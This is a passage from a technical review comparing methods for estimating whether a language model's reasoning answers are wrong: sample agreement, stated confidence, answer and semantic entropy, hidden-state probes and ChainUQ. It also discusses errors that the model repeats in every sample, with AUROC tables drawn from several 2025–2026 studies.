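Token-level confidence did not improve the vote. Althoubi weighted answers by various reliability scores in 280 combinations of method, benchmark and model, and none beat a simple majority vote by a statistically significant margin. The weighted and simple votes chose the same answer 98.5 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement. Althoubi did not test discarding low-confidence traces before the vote, as DeepConf can do.

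### How many samples are needed

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, measured what each additional sample contributes. They tested GPT OSS 20B, Qwen3-30B and an 8-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model on 17 tasks. When they drew several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of the traces that gave the majority answer. Their combined score is the mean of that average and the share of traces that gave that answer.

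| Domain | Signal | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Mathematics | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
| Mathematics | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Other science and technical subjects | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Other science and technical subjects | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
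| Other science and technical subjects | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
| Humanities | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

The combined score from two samples beat either signal alone from eight samples in all three domains, so Del and colleagues recommend taking a second sample and combining the signals. They did not test token entropy, but agreement alone from two samples scored 0.633 to 0.706, similar to the 0.673 that Braun and colleagues found for mean entropy from one trace on different questions.

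Agreement between two samples is a weak predictor partly because it has only two possible values. Suppose the samples disagree for 40 percent of wrong answers and 5 percent of right ones. Agreement is then tied in 59 percent of pairs of one wrong and one right answer, and its AUROC is 0.675. If stated confidence orders 70 percent of the tied pairs correctly, using it to break the ties raises the AUROC to 0.79. Any other reasonably good score, possibly including token entropy, could also break the ties.

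Ties become less common with more samples, but the combined score still beat the better single signal by 7.0 points in mathematics at eight samples, and by about 4 in the other domains, so the two signals probably contain different information. Althoubi, by contrast, found that a combination of six signals, fitted on MATH-500, did no better than agreement alone on the other benchmarks. Those six signals did not include a numerical stated confidence, and the fitted weights may not have carried over to the other benchmarks. Del and colleagues used equal weights and found that the exact weights hardly mattered.

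They also conclude that the signals combine best in mathematics, where the combined score with two samples had an AUROC 12.9 points higher than a single stated confidence. However, about 60 percent of that gain comes from AIME, which has only 60 problems but counts as one of the three mathematics tasks. Without AIME, the average gain would be 7.9 points, not much more than the 6.4 in the other two domains.

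With eight samples, agreement also overtook stated confidence on AIME, physics, engineering and law. On law, agreement scored 0.668 and stated confidence scored 0.594.

### Answer entropy and semantic entropy

Grouping answers by meaning may be unnecessary when the answers are numbers or option letters. Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Models Hesitate*, an ACL student research workshop paper, using five samples per question. Their "answer instability" is the answer entropy of complete solutions, without grouping by meaning.

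| Model | AUROC, answer instability | AUROC, semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.799 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.793 | 0.766 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| GPT-4o | 0.643 | 0.609 |

The near tie is weak evidence about semantic entropy in general, because Arana and colleagues grouped answers by exact match after normalising them. They acknowledge that this makes the two scores functionally equivalent on their tasks. They did not test free-text answers, for which semantic entropy was designed.

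The AUROC for answer instability was 0.680 on GSM8K problems, 0.656 on multiple-choice questions and 0.963 on instructions with a formal constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. The last figure is misleading because the recorded "answer" for these tasks was whether a program found that the output met the constraint. A user with that program can check the output and doesn't need an uncertainty score.

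In Braun and colleagues' tests, semantic entropy over ten answers was hardly better than the mean token entropy of one trace. Althoubi's answer entropy scored far higher with only eight samples, so the number of samples cannot explain the difference. The two studies used different models and mostly different questions, and Althoubi's exact matching avoids errors in grouping answers. Without a direct comparison, it is uncertain how much sampling helps.

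Lucky guesses also limit how well any of these scores can predict errors on multiple-choice questions, as they probably did for Llama 3.3 70B on GPQA Diamond. On the same benchmark, Gemma-3-12B got 38.6 percent of the questions with readable answers right, compared with 25 percent by chance. Althoubi calculates that about half of its right answers were lucky, which limits the AUROC of any score to 0.735, and agreement reached 0.605.

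### Trained probes and ChainUQ

A hidden-state probe is a small classifier trained on the model's internal states for answers already marked right or wrong. Running it adds almost no compute to a trace. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, the main probe on Gemma 3 4B had an AUROC of 0.805, about 10 points above output entropy. Performance depended heavily on the layer, with an AUROC of 0.619 for a probe on the first layer and 0.837 for one on a middle layer.

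Most interfaces do not give users the internal states that a probe needs. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* therefore trains a reasoning model to state the confidence that a probe assigns to its answers. On factual questions, the probe was well calibrated, while the model's original stated confidence was too high. Users of the trained model would need only its text, but the developer would need labelled answers and the model's weights to train it.

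*ChainUQ* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the reasoning to a probe. In the main experiments, Llama-3.1-8B writes a trace, which the method divides into claims and a conclusion. A classifier with about 2 million parameters uses the hidden states to estimate the probability that the conclusion is correct. A second language model, Mistral Small (24 billion parameters), then judges whether each step is supported, follows from earlier steps and helps to justify the conclusion. A final stage adjusts the first estimate using these judgements and other features, including token uncertainty.

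They trained the classifier on HotpotQA and tested it there and on three other question-answering datasets. SAPLMA and UHead are earlier probes.

| AUROC | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | bAbI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.513 | 0.497 | 0.383 | 0.477 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.604 | 0.714 | 0.641 |
| UHead | 0.745 | 0.614 | 0.726 | 0.625 |
| ChainUQ | 0.759 | 0.625 | 0.751 | 0.658 |

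Mean token entropy was no better than chance on any of the four datasets, so the trained methods had a large advantage over it, but most of that advantage came from training a probe at all. Yu and colleagues report an average gain of 3.1 percent, which matches a comparison with UHead. Compared with the best rival on each dataset, the average gain is 1.8 percent, and the lead on MuSiQue is only 0.001.

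The adjustment stage had a lower calibration error than a standard method on HotpotQA (0.011 against 0.020), but a slightly higher one on MuSiQue (0.020 against 0.017). Yu and colleagues say that ChainUQ transfers without further fine-tuning, but they used validation examples from each new dataset to set the adjustment stage. The main results therefore do not show how well ChainUQ's confidence would be calibrated on a task without labelled answers.

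The second model also adds computation. Processing a token takes roughly as many calculations as a model has parameters, whether the model is reading or writing. A 24-billion-parameter model therefore needs about three times as much computation to read a trace as an 8-billion-parameter model needs to write it, although reading is faster because the model can process the tokens in parallel. With about the same computation, a user could sample three more traces from the smaller model and measure agreement among the four. The main comparison includes no sampling-based method, so it is unclear which use of the computation would find more errors.

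### When every sample repeats the same error

Checking whether sampled answers agree does not detect an error when the model makes the same mistake every time. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (Chaudhury, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which five sampled solutions all reach the same wrong answer, 20. The answer entropy is zero, just as it would be if all five were right.

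In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how well different methods find such errors. They asked four models short science and trivia questions and drew 15 samples for each wrong answer. They tested the methods separately on errors that all 15 samples repeated and on the remaining errors. The table shows averages over the four models and two datasets.

| Method | AUROC, errors that vary | AUROC, errors repeated every time |
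|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| P(True) | 0.79 | 0.66 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Probes on two models | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost directly from the definition, because identical answers have zero entropy. The result for token probabilities is more informative because it shows that a score from a single answer also loses most of its value on these errors, so it cannot reliably detect errors that agreement between answers fails to reveal.

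This matters for Thoria and colleagues' argument that token-level features should help with committed failures, in which a model may repeat the same wrong answer. Their data do not clearly support that argument. Adding the features to agreement helped Gemma, which they classified as committed, less than it helped either of the two models they classified as persistent, although the differences are well within the uncertainty. Tan and colleagues' questions involve little reasoning, so long reasoning traces might still contain signs of doubt that short answers lack.

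Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that varying errors became much rarer as models got larger, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Repeated errors therefore make up a larger share of the mistakes in larger models.

Reasoning also makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi ran Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with their reasoning mode on and off, so each comparison used the same weights. For each problem, Althoubi calculated the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers match. For example, if three of four wrong answers are 20 and the fourth is 15, three of the six pairs match and the chance is 50 percent. Reasoning raised this chance in all ten comparisons. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, it rose from 38 to 51 percent. The increase remained when Althoubi compared only problems on which both modes produced several errors.

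But reasoning also makes errors rarer. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average. Agreement remained a good predictor with reasoning on, though slightly worse than with reasoning off. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, its AUROC was 0.918 with reasoning and 0.952 without. Del and colleagues also found agreement was a weaker signal when GPT OSS 20B reasoned at length than when it reasoned briefly.

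High agreement can therefore be misleading on hard questions. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 averaged 89 percent agreement on GPQA, but when at least 80 percent of its samples agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 percent of the time. Althoubi cautions that these measurements came from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model versions. Some of the agreement also came from the position of the answer options. According to Althoubi's summary, shuffling the options lowered the majority answer's accuracy from 50 to 29 percent.

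Chaudhury and colleagues try to detect repeated errors by having the model compare pairs of its own solutions. They turn its preferences into a ranking, repeat the process with different pairs, and treat an unstable ranking as a warning. On MATH-500, adding this signal to answer entropy raised the AUROC by 0.024 to 0.036 in all five models. On HotpotQA, which depends more on retrieving facts, the rankings carried little information. The method also needs many comparisons after the initial five samples, and the same compute could generate more samples instead.

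Their AUROCs are not comparable with those of other studies, because they count a question as unreliable if even one of the five samples is wrong. A question is therefore always unreliable if its samples truly disagree, and answer entropy can miss only the questions on which all five samples give the same wrong answer. If the program recognised all equivalent answers, answer entropy's AUROC of 0.816 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on MATH-500 would mean that about 37 percent of the unreliable questions were of this kind.

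A second model can help because different models often make different mistakes. When Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error in every sample, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6 percent of the time. Tan and colleagues therefore gave the first model's answer to a second model and trained a probe on the second model's hidden states as well. For repeated errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, this raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.879 with Llama-3.1-70B as the second model, and to 0.845 with the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B. The second model only processes the finished answer, which takes far less compute than sampling 15 answers, but the method needs labelled examples and access to both models' weights.
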